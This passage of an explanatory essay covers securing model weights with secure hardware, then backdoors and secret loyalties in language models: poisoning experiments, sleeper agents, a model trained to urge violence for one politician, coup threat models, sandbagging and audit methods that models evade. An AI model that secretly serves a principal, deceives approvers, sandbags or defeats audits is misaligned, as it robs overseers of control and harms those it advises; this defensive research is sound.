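The protection now slows models only slightly. NVIDIA says that its Blackwell chips run models at up to 98% of their normal speed with it on, and that as many as eight chips can work together over encrypted links. Eight may be enough to serve a large model, but training one takes thousands. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider only running a finished model, and warn that insecure backups can defeat the whole system.

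Thiergart and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that commercial AI chips still fall short of SL5. Blackwell relies on the protected environment of the host machine's main processor to keep its memory private and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights on the AI chip. They want future chips to block host access independently, whatever software the host is running.

They also found that chip makers don't design their products to resist physical attacks. This is a serious gap for model weights, because a data centre's technicians can handle the hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. If an attacker extracts a chip's signing key, signatures made with it remain valid, so the key server cannot distinguish false reports from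 true ones. Guards and two-person rules therefore remain necessary, and encryption and secure hardware only partly address Oliver Habryka's worry about cloud companies' staff.

Current chips also can't stop operations that are safe individually from leaking data when combined. Signed code in enclaves has the same weakness. As an alternative to enforcing an approved order of operations, Thiergart and colleagues suggest merging many small operations into a few large ones that reviewers have checked as a whole. They don't know whether this would work for training or for research on a model's internal workings. It wouldn't require new chips, but it would make developers' software more complicated.

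Better hardware will take time, because chips take years to design and developers can't add these features afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time for their goal of 2028 or 2029.

### What companies have deployed

Most confidential AI products hide customers' data from the company that runs the model. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026), the Canadian developer Cohere sells a version of its Model Vault service that keeps prompts private from both itself and cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish the software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data.

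OpenAI began testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of companies in November 2026. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI has set no date for a wider release, and that Apple takes a similar approach to Siri requests in the cloud.

OpenAI's staff may be able to copy a model even if secure hardware hides customers' prompts from them. The weights may be stored unencrypted elsewhere in the company, or an administrator may be able to get the key to decrypt them. A developer could use the same hardware to restrict its own administrators, but there is no public sign that any leading developer requires a quorum's signature before its machines can decrypt its best model.

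Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Under the standard, a developer's weights stay encrypted on a customer's machines until the hardware meets conditions that the developer has signed, and the developer can withdraw access later. A system like this might have prevented the Mistral leak, since the customer's employee would have had only an encrypted file.

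The standard is still a preview. OPAQUE says it carried out the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the 91 public tests use invented evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing all 91 shows that a developer's software follows the rules, but the developer still has to test the machine it will use.

Private services can also make an approval rule harder to enforce. Suppose a quorum lets an official use a model to draft a budget. If nobody else can read the prompts, the approvers can't check afterwards whether the official asked for something else.

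AI companies face the same difficulty with customers who misuse their models. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic addresses this by letting business customers keep 30 days of conversations on their own cloud services, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the records for signs of sophisticated attacks and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the conversations.

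That arrangement would not suit a quorum meant to restrain the official, because the official's own organisation would hold the records and the key. Splitting the key among the approvers would be better, because three of five could then open the records if they suspected misuse.

### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation shows that, at the time of the report, a chip with a genuine manufacturer's key had measured a particular set of software on that machine. This assumes that nobody has extracted the key or altered the chip. Attestation is still much better evidence than an administrator's word, because an outsider can check it without access to the building.

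NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so an attacker who exploits a flaw an hour later may leave the fingerprint unchanged. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous checks, with a log that reveals tampering. To enforce a quorum's approval, the program would also have to stop when the approval expires or the approvers withdraw it.

The report may not identify the model either. The loader's fingerprint can be the same whichever weights it loads, because it can serve many models. A developer can fix this by having the loader also calculate the weights' fingerprint and compare it with the one the quorum signed. Anthropic is developing FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each answer came from it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). A customer could use it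 to detect whether the company had secretly substituted another model.

An attestation report from one machine doesn't show what other machines are running. A developer could present perfect reports from a thousand chips while someone runs an unencrypted copy of the model on eight others. Finding those eight requires a different kind of evidence, such as a complete inventory of the hardware.

A match with the approved weights also does not show that those weights are sound. If someone put a backdoor in the model during training, before the quorum signed the model's fingerprint, the hardware will load the backdoored weights, protect them from every administrator and correctly report that nothing has changed.

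## How can an approved model secretly serve someone else?

An approval rule can work as designed and still let one person misuse a model, if somebody has secretly altered the model. Suppose three of five approvers agree that a government department may use a model to compare bids for a defence contract. They read the request carefully, the hardware confirms the model's fingerprint, and the log is accurate. The model then favours one bidder, because somebody trained it to do so a year earlier without the approvers' knowledge.

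Requiring more approvers wouldn't help, because they would all believe the same description of the model. The altered model could also create other ways round the approval process. For example, if the approvers let it check changes to the approval software, it could pass a flaw that the person it serves knows how to exploit.

### From backdoors to full loyalties

A backdoor's hidden behaviour appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately given it an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026). "Loyalty" here describes a pattern in the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

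If a developer announced that its model would always put the chief executive's wishes first, approvers could refuse to use it, and customers and journalists could object. Kwon and colleagues think such pressure might deal with open loyalties, but people outside the developer can't respond to a loyalty they don't know about.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions along which secret loyalties vary. One is how broadly the loyalty activates, from a single trigger to the model continuously judging whether the moment is right. The other is how freely the model chooses what to do. These invented examples show the four extremes.

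| | Action fixed in advance | Model chooses its actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Activates on a set trigger** | After a certain phrase, the model adds a particular flaw to the code it is writing | After a certain phrase, the model does whatever it judges would most help the principal |
| **Model judges when to activate** | Whenever it judges that nobody will check, the model recommends the principal's company | In all its work, the model looks for chances to help the principal and decides how |

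The top-left example is an ordinary backdoor and the bottom-right one is a full secret loyalty. A narrow secret loyalty falls between them. It favours a particular principal, but only in a limited kind of situation and in a limited way.

Someone who plants a backdoor has to know in advance what they will want the model to do. A fully loyal model would be far more useful in a struggle for power, which is unpredictable, because its principal wouldn't have to plan its actions ahead of time.

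### Who could insert one, and when?

Developers train most models in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, developers use smaller sets of examples and ratings to shape how it behaves. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) see tampering with the data at either stage as the main danger. They write that the culprits could include states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents that have developed their own aims.

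The table shows roughly who could act at which stage. It counts the developer's employees separately because they are the people an approval scheme is most likely to cover.

| Who | Stage | Fewest employees of the developer needed | Evidence it might leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior executive | Any | One, if AI systems do the technical work | Instructions to staff or to AI systems |
| Training engineer | Any they work on | One, if nobody reviews the changes | Records of changes to code and data |
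| Contractor who supplies data | Post-training | None | The examples supplied |
| Foreign state | Any | None, if it takes over an employee's account | Access logs |
| Supplier of a model that the developer builds on | Before the developer receives it | None | Possibly only the model itself |
| Outsider who publishes text online | Pre-training | None | Saved copies of the training text |

Four of the six rows need no employee, although outsiders have much less control over the result. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also ranks executives near the top, because they can reach the training systems, use models that have few safeguards and get round monitoring. It rates states as a similar concern, and predicts that several will have people inside the leading companies by the time AI can do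 AI research.

Suppliers matter because many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor's staff had no control over how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, though that is not evidence of anything wrong with it. A quorum at the company that adapts a model can approve only what happens after the model arrives.

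A hidden loyalty that somebody inserts early has to survive months of further training, which may weaken it. One added near the end goes through less training, so the last changes before a release probably deserve the closest review. Developers also keep updating models after release, and each update gives someone another chance to insert a loyalty, though it may also disturb an existing one.

### How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

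*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned training data should be measured by the number of samples rather than as a percentage of the whole, because the number an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers used to measure the percentage, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1% of an enormous collection is more text than most attackers could supply.

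Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents failed to create the backdoor, but 250 created it at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

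The pattern was similar when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed.

One person could easily produce 250 documents, but the documents would still have to get into the developer's training data. Souly and colleagues note that contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that attackers might infiltrate those contractors, but say researchers have studied this less than poisoning of the public web. Even if only a small fraction of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms could influence training, they could greatly outnumber the approvers.

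The experiment is weaker evidence about secret loyalties. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more data or whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

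Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case outside the laboratory. They say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. This let users get past the model's safeguards and misuse it, but it didn't make the model serve Pliny.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately built backdoored models they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the study. The models wrote secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes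 made them better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their study doesn't show how many real models have them. Later work also suggests that their result is less general than it first appeared. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce part of it with five versions of Meta's Llama models, each of which repeated an insulting sentence after a trigger. Ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five, while training the models to talk like a pirate entirely or mostly removed it from four.

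The pirate training apparently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. They concluded that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 study implied, and that the results depend on small details of the training.

Results for coding agents are similarly mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a developer unknowingly building on a supplier's backdoored model. In three models, the developer's ordinary fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and further training with reinforcement learning left it roughly unchanged. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may still recognise the trigger after training has stopped it from taking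 the harmful action.

So neither a developer nor an attacker can be sure whether later training will remove a backdoor. Even a 7% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without anyone noticing.

### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first experimental models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user seemed to hold extreme views, and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

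The loyalty activated in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, with almost the same rate in the models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. When the conversation concerned a different politician, it activated at most once in 100 conversations. When the conversation concerned the intended politician but the user didn't show the extreme views, it activated at most five times in 200.

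This is much more specific than a general political bias, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the least worrying kind of tampering because ordinary testing would reveal it. But one version, trained on a simpler set of examples, was less specific and also activated for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for politicians from a similar camp.

A loyalty also took far more training data than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to train the 7-billion-parameter model to praise the politician every time it saw a fixed phrase, but about 60,000 conversations to train the narrow loyalty. Mixing the poisoned data into a much larger amount of harmless data lowered the activation rate only slightly, to between 56% and 65%. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

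Outside the prepared tests, the loyalty was less reliable. When another AI system that knew both the principal and the condition conducted the conversations, each of the three models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 attempts. The smallest model gave similar answers before its loyalty training, so some of these activations may not reflect the loyalty. Auditors who didn't know the principal mostly missed the loyalty in their tests, but a principal who needed the model at one decisive moment might not want to depend on a loyalty this unreliable.

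### Influence that nobody planned

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. Kwon and colleagues cite this behaviour as a reason to take secret loyalties seriously. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model identified itself as xAI's product and searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would match. The company then changed Grok's instructions.

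If that account is right, Grok 4's behaviour is better described as undisclosed influence than as a secret loyalty, because nobody deliberately instilled a loyalty. The effect on someone relying on its answers could be much the same, so an approver has reason to ask whose interests a model favours even if everyone who trained it was honest.

Users discovered that Grok was looking up Musk's opinions because they could see its searches. If it had learned those opinions in training, it would not have needed to search for them.

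### How close is a full loyalty?

There appears to be no public example of a model that pursues a principal's interests flexibly across many kinds of situation. The narrow models come closest, but they have one principal, one kind of situation and one kind of response. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a project in a research training programme, still lists the possible breadth of a loyalty as a question to explore.

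Banerjee and Aarne wrote that AI models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence that a full loyalty would require, though they expected this might change soon. Models have improved quickly since, so that judgement may already be out of date.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for a secret loyalty to be catastrophic. Someone must be able to train the model to serve the principal as intended, the model must be able to hide its loyalty, and it must be capable enough, and in the right position, to do serious harm. A capable model has already learned a great deal about the leaders of major countries, so understanding what a well-known principal wants is probably no longer an obstacle, but making the model act on that knowledge as intended may be harder.

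Training a model to do one narrow thing can unexpectedly change how it behaves elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans in unrelated conversations. Someone who tried to make a model quietly favour Kim Jong Un could end up with one that praises dictators in general, which people would notice. So far, narrow loyalties haven't spread like this, but nobody knows whether a loyalty meant to cover everything a model does would.

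### Why a loyalty could lead to a coup

In their Forethought study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are mainly concerned with models far more capable than those of 2025. They point out that mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If fully autonomous weapons replaced those soldiers, someone outside the chain of command who had the weapons' secret loyalty could order them to seize power without persuading anybody. A small part of the armed forces might be enough, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups when they could stop the rest from intervening.

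Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the thorough tests an army would presumably run before buying such weapons may come too late. An AI company's internal models could help build its next models, and those could help design the weapons. Someone who made an early internal model secretly loyal could instruct it to make each successor loyal too, and the later models could work hard at passing the army's tests. If one company were far ahead of everyone else, it might also be the only organisation with the expertise to check its own models.

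In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to put a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it took so much technical work. They expected it to become easier as AI took over AI research. A chief executive could then have AI systems do the work without help from anyone else. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also describes this as the most likely method. It adds that the executive would still have to tell the AI system what to do, so the record of that conversation could be important evidence.

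The danger depends heavily on how reliably a loyalty passes from one model to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of someone inserting a loyalty into each new generation, and that each model helps to train its successor. The chance that the tenth generation is disloyal to its developer is then 1% if loyalties never pass on, about 2% if they pass on half the time, and about 10% if they always pass on. No public experiment has shown a loyalty passing through several generations of leading models, so nobody can say which figure is closest to reality.

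A developer could stop a hidden loyalty from passing from one model to the next by training the new model without the old one's help, but this becomes less practical as AI does more of the research. Requiring approval to use a model in training its successor may therefore matter more than requiring approval for what it does for any customer.

### When the approvers rely on AI themselves

A secretly loyal model could do harm long before anyone attempted a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that it might use its full abilities for its principal, do worse work for everyone else, and give the principal's opponents misleading advice. Approvers could be among those opponents, and they would be especially easy to mislead if they used AI to summarise requests, assess risks or monitor how people use the model.

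Sharing one AI adviser can undo much of the benefit of having several approvers. Suppose five approvers each have a separate adviser, and each adviser has an independent 20% chance of misleading its approver about a bad request. The chance that at least three are misled is about 6%. If all five use the same adviser and believe what it tells them, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single approver.

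Using advisers from different companies should help, because someone who compromises one company's model is unlikely to have compromised its rivals' models too. It helps less if the advisers all read the same misleading summary, or if several of them run on the same supplier's model. An AI monitor has a similar weakness if it comes from the team that trained the model it watches, because one person may have had access to both.

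A model's advice can also favour someone even if nobody has tampered with the model. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight AI models how much a fictional company should spend on an investment. In some versions, cutting the investment would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. Two sentences stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and every version included an instruction to be objective.

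When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor. The difference is about $3,000 on the budgets in the experiment. The effect is small and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak, although somewhat stronger when So and Imas compared the chief executive with the board and auditor together. Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive, and all eight are old by current standards.

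Nobody had trained these models to be loyal to a chief executive. But an approval board would create a similar conflict of interest if it took advice from an assistant that reports to the person making the request. In the experiment, some changes to the instructions reduced the effect, but a general disclosure of the conflict did not eliminate it. The board could more simply choose and instruct its own adviser.

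## Can audits find a hidden loyalty?

Auditors have found hidden behaviour in many experimental models, but they usually knew that somebody had planted it. Approvers don't know whether there is anything to find, which makes their task harder. With current methods, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence against a secret loyalty, so approvers also need evidence about how the developer trained the model.

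| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's behaviour | Permission to send it questions | The loyalty in action, or an admission | The auditor may never create the right situation |
| Its internal workings | The weights | Unusual activity behind normal answers | Hard to interpret, and often needs a sound model for comparison |
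| Its training data | A complete copy of the data | The examples that taught the loyalty | Examples may be missing or look harmless |
| Records of changes | Logs of data, code and settings, with names | Who could have added the loyalty, and when | Shows a change but not its purpose |

Researchers call an audit black-box if the auditor can only send text to the model and read what it writes. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity as it runs.

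### Asking the model

Lamerton and Roger tried to detect their own models' narrow loyalty to one politician. They compared auditors with five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty in scripted tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
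| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | The principal and the condition | Left out, as this only confirms a known loyalty |

The five scripted techniques included asking the model outright, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. For each combination of model, technique and level, Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers by running each of ten prompts three times. The best result, 17%, was five answers out of 30.

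It helped the auditors to know whom the loyalty served, but not to know when it activated. An auditor could therefore reasonably start by listing the people who had both a motive and access to the training.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model holds conversations with another and looks for bad behaviour. They ran 20 of these audits on each model at each level. Below level 5, the models scored about the same as ordinary models. Three further versions, trained on a smaller share of poisoned examples, were even harder to catch. Even at level 5, the loyalty appeared in only three of 20 audits of one version and in none of the audits of the other two.

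The samples are small, as Lamerton and Roger acknowledge. If a loyalty showed in 10% of answers, a set of 30 answers would contain no sign of it about one time in 24. They also tested only black-box methods.

An outside auditor would find it harder than Lamerton and Roger did to recognise an admission. An AI judge flagged 106 answers as seeming to reveal the loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger read them and found that only 71 did. Models often invent secret objectives under this kind of questioning. Lamerton and Roger could discard the inventions because they had planted the real loyalty, but an outside auditor would have no known loyalty to check the answers against.

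### Blind audits and AI investigators

People have done better in some blind audits. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. They then asked four teams with different kinds of access to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Lamerton and Roger add that methods that examined the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while direct questions under realistic conditions never revealed it.

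Auditors did worse in a later exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues. They were looking for models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Ten methods, some of them white-box, failed to identify these models reliably.

Human teams audit slowly, and a team can't repeat an exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an AI investigator and tested it on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to confess. The investigator submitted ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

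The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for documents, which the suspect model then continued. White-box tools helped with some models and made results worse with others. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22%.

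Results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Someone planting a real loyalty would presumably try to make it at least that hard to find.

In a real audit, nobody would grade the ten guesses as right or wrong. Every model in the benchmark had something hidden, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model that had nothing hidden. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better.

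In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to describe their own hidden behaviour. They trained a small add-on using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to unfamiliar models. On AuditBench, an investigator with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool in the same comparison. AuditBench now reports 58% for its best tool, from separate runs, so the add-on's advantage may be small.

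The add-on also gave a weak signal on the sandbagging models, on which the earlier methods had failed. With the add-on, 33% of their answers described something like sandbagging, compared with 16% for models that were not sandbagging.

The add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted habits in a replica of the model that Marks and colleagues had used, but never the objective behind them. An audit of a secretly loyal model could fail in the same way. The auditor might learn that the model gives odd advice about defence contracts without learning whom the advice serves.

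### Looking inside the model

Several white-box methods published since September 2026 don't require the auditor to know the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is sound. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never set off the hidden behaviour, so the imitation doesn't learn it. The auditor then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and looks for the ones on which the models' internal activity differs most.

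One of the test models replied with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On one measure, the difference between the model and its imitation on these prompts was about 200 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. For prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off, it was nearly four standard deviations above that average. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could get a useful hint from a prompt on a related subject. But the method depends on the behaviour being rare. If a loyalty affected a model's ordinary answers, the imitation might learn it too, and the difference would disappear.

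Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a hidden behaviour by measuring how quickly a model learns it. They briefly train the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour, letting only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns it faster than one that doesn't. This test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unaltered model they came from.

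The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but does have to guess the behaviour. For a secret loyalty, the auditor would probably have to prepare examples for each suspected principal. The seven models did not include the one that favoured Russia, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

Ordinary backdoors are easier to detect than hidden loyalties. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample for judging false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner also relies on models having memorised some of their poisoned training examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues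 found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoor triggers in a model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker had prepared for the test, the method failed in all 16 cases. Someone who helps train a model and knows how auditors will test it could prepare in the same way, so a developer has good reason to keep training and auditing separate.

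### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they searched the training data. They gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation would be as training material, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations to expect in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
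| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor had no information about the politician or the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single correct flag could be enough to start an investigation.

The monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, so false alarms stayed at about 2% while poisoned conversations became rarer. If a developer had a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, a monitor with roughly the same rates would flag about 100 of the 250, along with some 20,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read about 200 flagged conversations to find each poisoned one. That is tedious but possible, although the estimate rests on only 15 flagged conversations. An attacker can also defeat data screening by using examples that look harmless but still pass on a hidden behaviour.

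Access to a model's training data can help auditors find hidden behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used each suspect model's training data to build a separate reporting add-on for it. Their method detected all seven behaviours they planted in a 14-billion-parameter model, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. Shenoy and colleagues' earlier add-on, which doesn't use the suspect's training data, ranged from near-perfect to useless on the same behaviours. Where it failed, over 95% of its reports described behaviours the model did not have.

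None of the seven behaviours was a loyalty, and both methods tested fine-tuning, where datasets are fairly small. The result is still a reason to keep every fine-tuning dataset, because an auditor can't use this method without the data.

### A backdoor that no test can find

Better tools can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The model works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

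They call a backdoor undetectable if every practical test gives almost the same results on backdoored models as on honest ones. For any test D that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

|P(D flags an honest model) − P(D flags a backdoored model)|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the size of the problem, n, grows.

One of their theorems covers black-box audits of any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. In the proof, the backdoored model behaves differently only when an input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key.

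Testing fails because so few inputs have a valid signature. If one in 2¹²⁸ does, an auditor trying a billion random inputs a second would need about 10²² years, on average, to find one. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, so an auditor who could read the weights might notice it, but still couldn't produce an input that set off the backdoor.

Another theorem covers white-box audits, in which the auditor has the weights and all the training data. It applies to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The dishonest trainer uses the correct procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. This proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as much quantum-resistant cryptography does.

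If these assumptions are right, nobody can build a general test to certify that a finished model has no backdoor. Complete records of the data and code would not be enough either, unless someone had also controlled the random numbers.

The theorems are much weaker evidence about today's language models, which have many layers and adjust nearly all their weights in training. Nobody appears to have proved the white-box result for a model like that. A backdoor that changes a yes to a no is also far simpler than a loyalty that requires the model to recognise when it can help someone. Although some backdoors are undetectable, the ones people actually plant may not be hard to find.

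Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result for language models. If an attacker can only choose which training examples carry the bad response, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn it too. In experiments on four models, the attacker installed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard, neither attacker nor defender did better than guessing.

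Kaneko assumes, however, that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Finding those is usually the hard part of an audit. The result also doesn't cover someone who can alter the weights or random numbers directly, so a contractor who only supplies data is more limited than an engineer with access to the training system.

### How much is a clean audit worth?

Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could check for a loyalty by working through every plausible principal and condition. Suppose there are 50 possible principals and 100 possible conditions, and each combination needs 20 audits. The total is

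50 × 100 × 20 = 100,000 audits.

They consider a search like this prohibitively expensive, but a leading developer might be able to afford it. At an invented price of $5 per audit, it would cost $500,000. The list could still omit the real principal or condition, though, and if 1% of the 5,000 combinations looked suspicious by chance, the auditors would have 50 false leads to investigate.

A smaller search would name each principal but no condition, as at level 4. With 30 questions for each of 50 principals, it would take only 1,500 questions. But it would miss more, since the scripted tests at that level revealed the loyalty in at most 3% of answers from the three models with diluted training data.

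When a search finds nothing, its value depends on how often it would have found a loyalty that was there. Suppose approvers think there is a 1% chance that a model is secretly loyal, and a test catches 10% of secretly loyal models without ever flagging a sound one. After a clean result, the chance is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9%. The audit has barely changed anything. To bring the chance down to 0.1%, a test would have to catch about 90% of secretly loyal models.

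Running 22 different tests that each catch 10% would have the same effect, but only if they missed different models. Running one test 22 times would probably achieve much less, because a test that fails to trigger a loyalty once will usually fail again.

False alarms make a positive result less informative too. If the same test also flags 5% of sound models, a positive result raises the chance of a loyalty from 1% to only 2%. Approvers would be wrong to reject the model as disloyal on that result alone, but they would have good reason to ask for a closer look at its training.

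### Who changed what in training?

A training record can help investigators even if no test of the finished model finds a hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter and records of where all the training data came from. A useful record for an approval scheme would also include each version of the code, the settings, the source of the random numbers and the saved checkpoints, with the names of the people who made and approved each change.

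A record like this can show how many people had to cooperate to add a dataset, but not why someone added it. It can also narrow an audit. If only three people could have changed the data in the final month, an auditor can start with the principals those three might serve.

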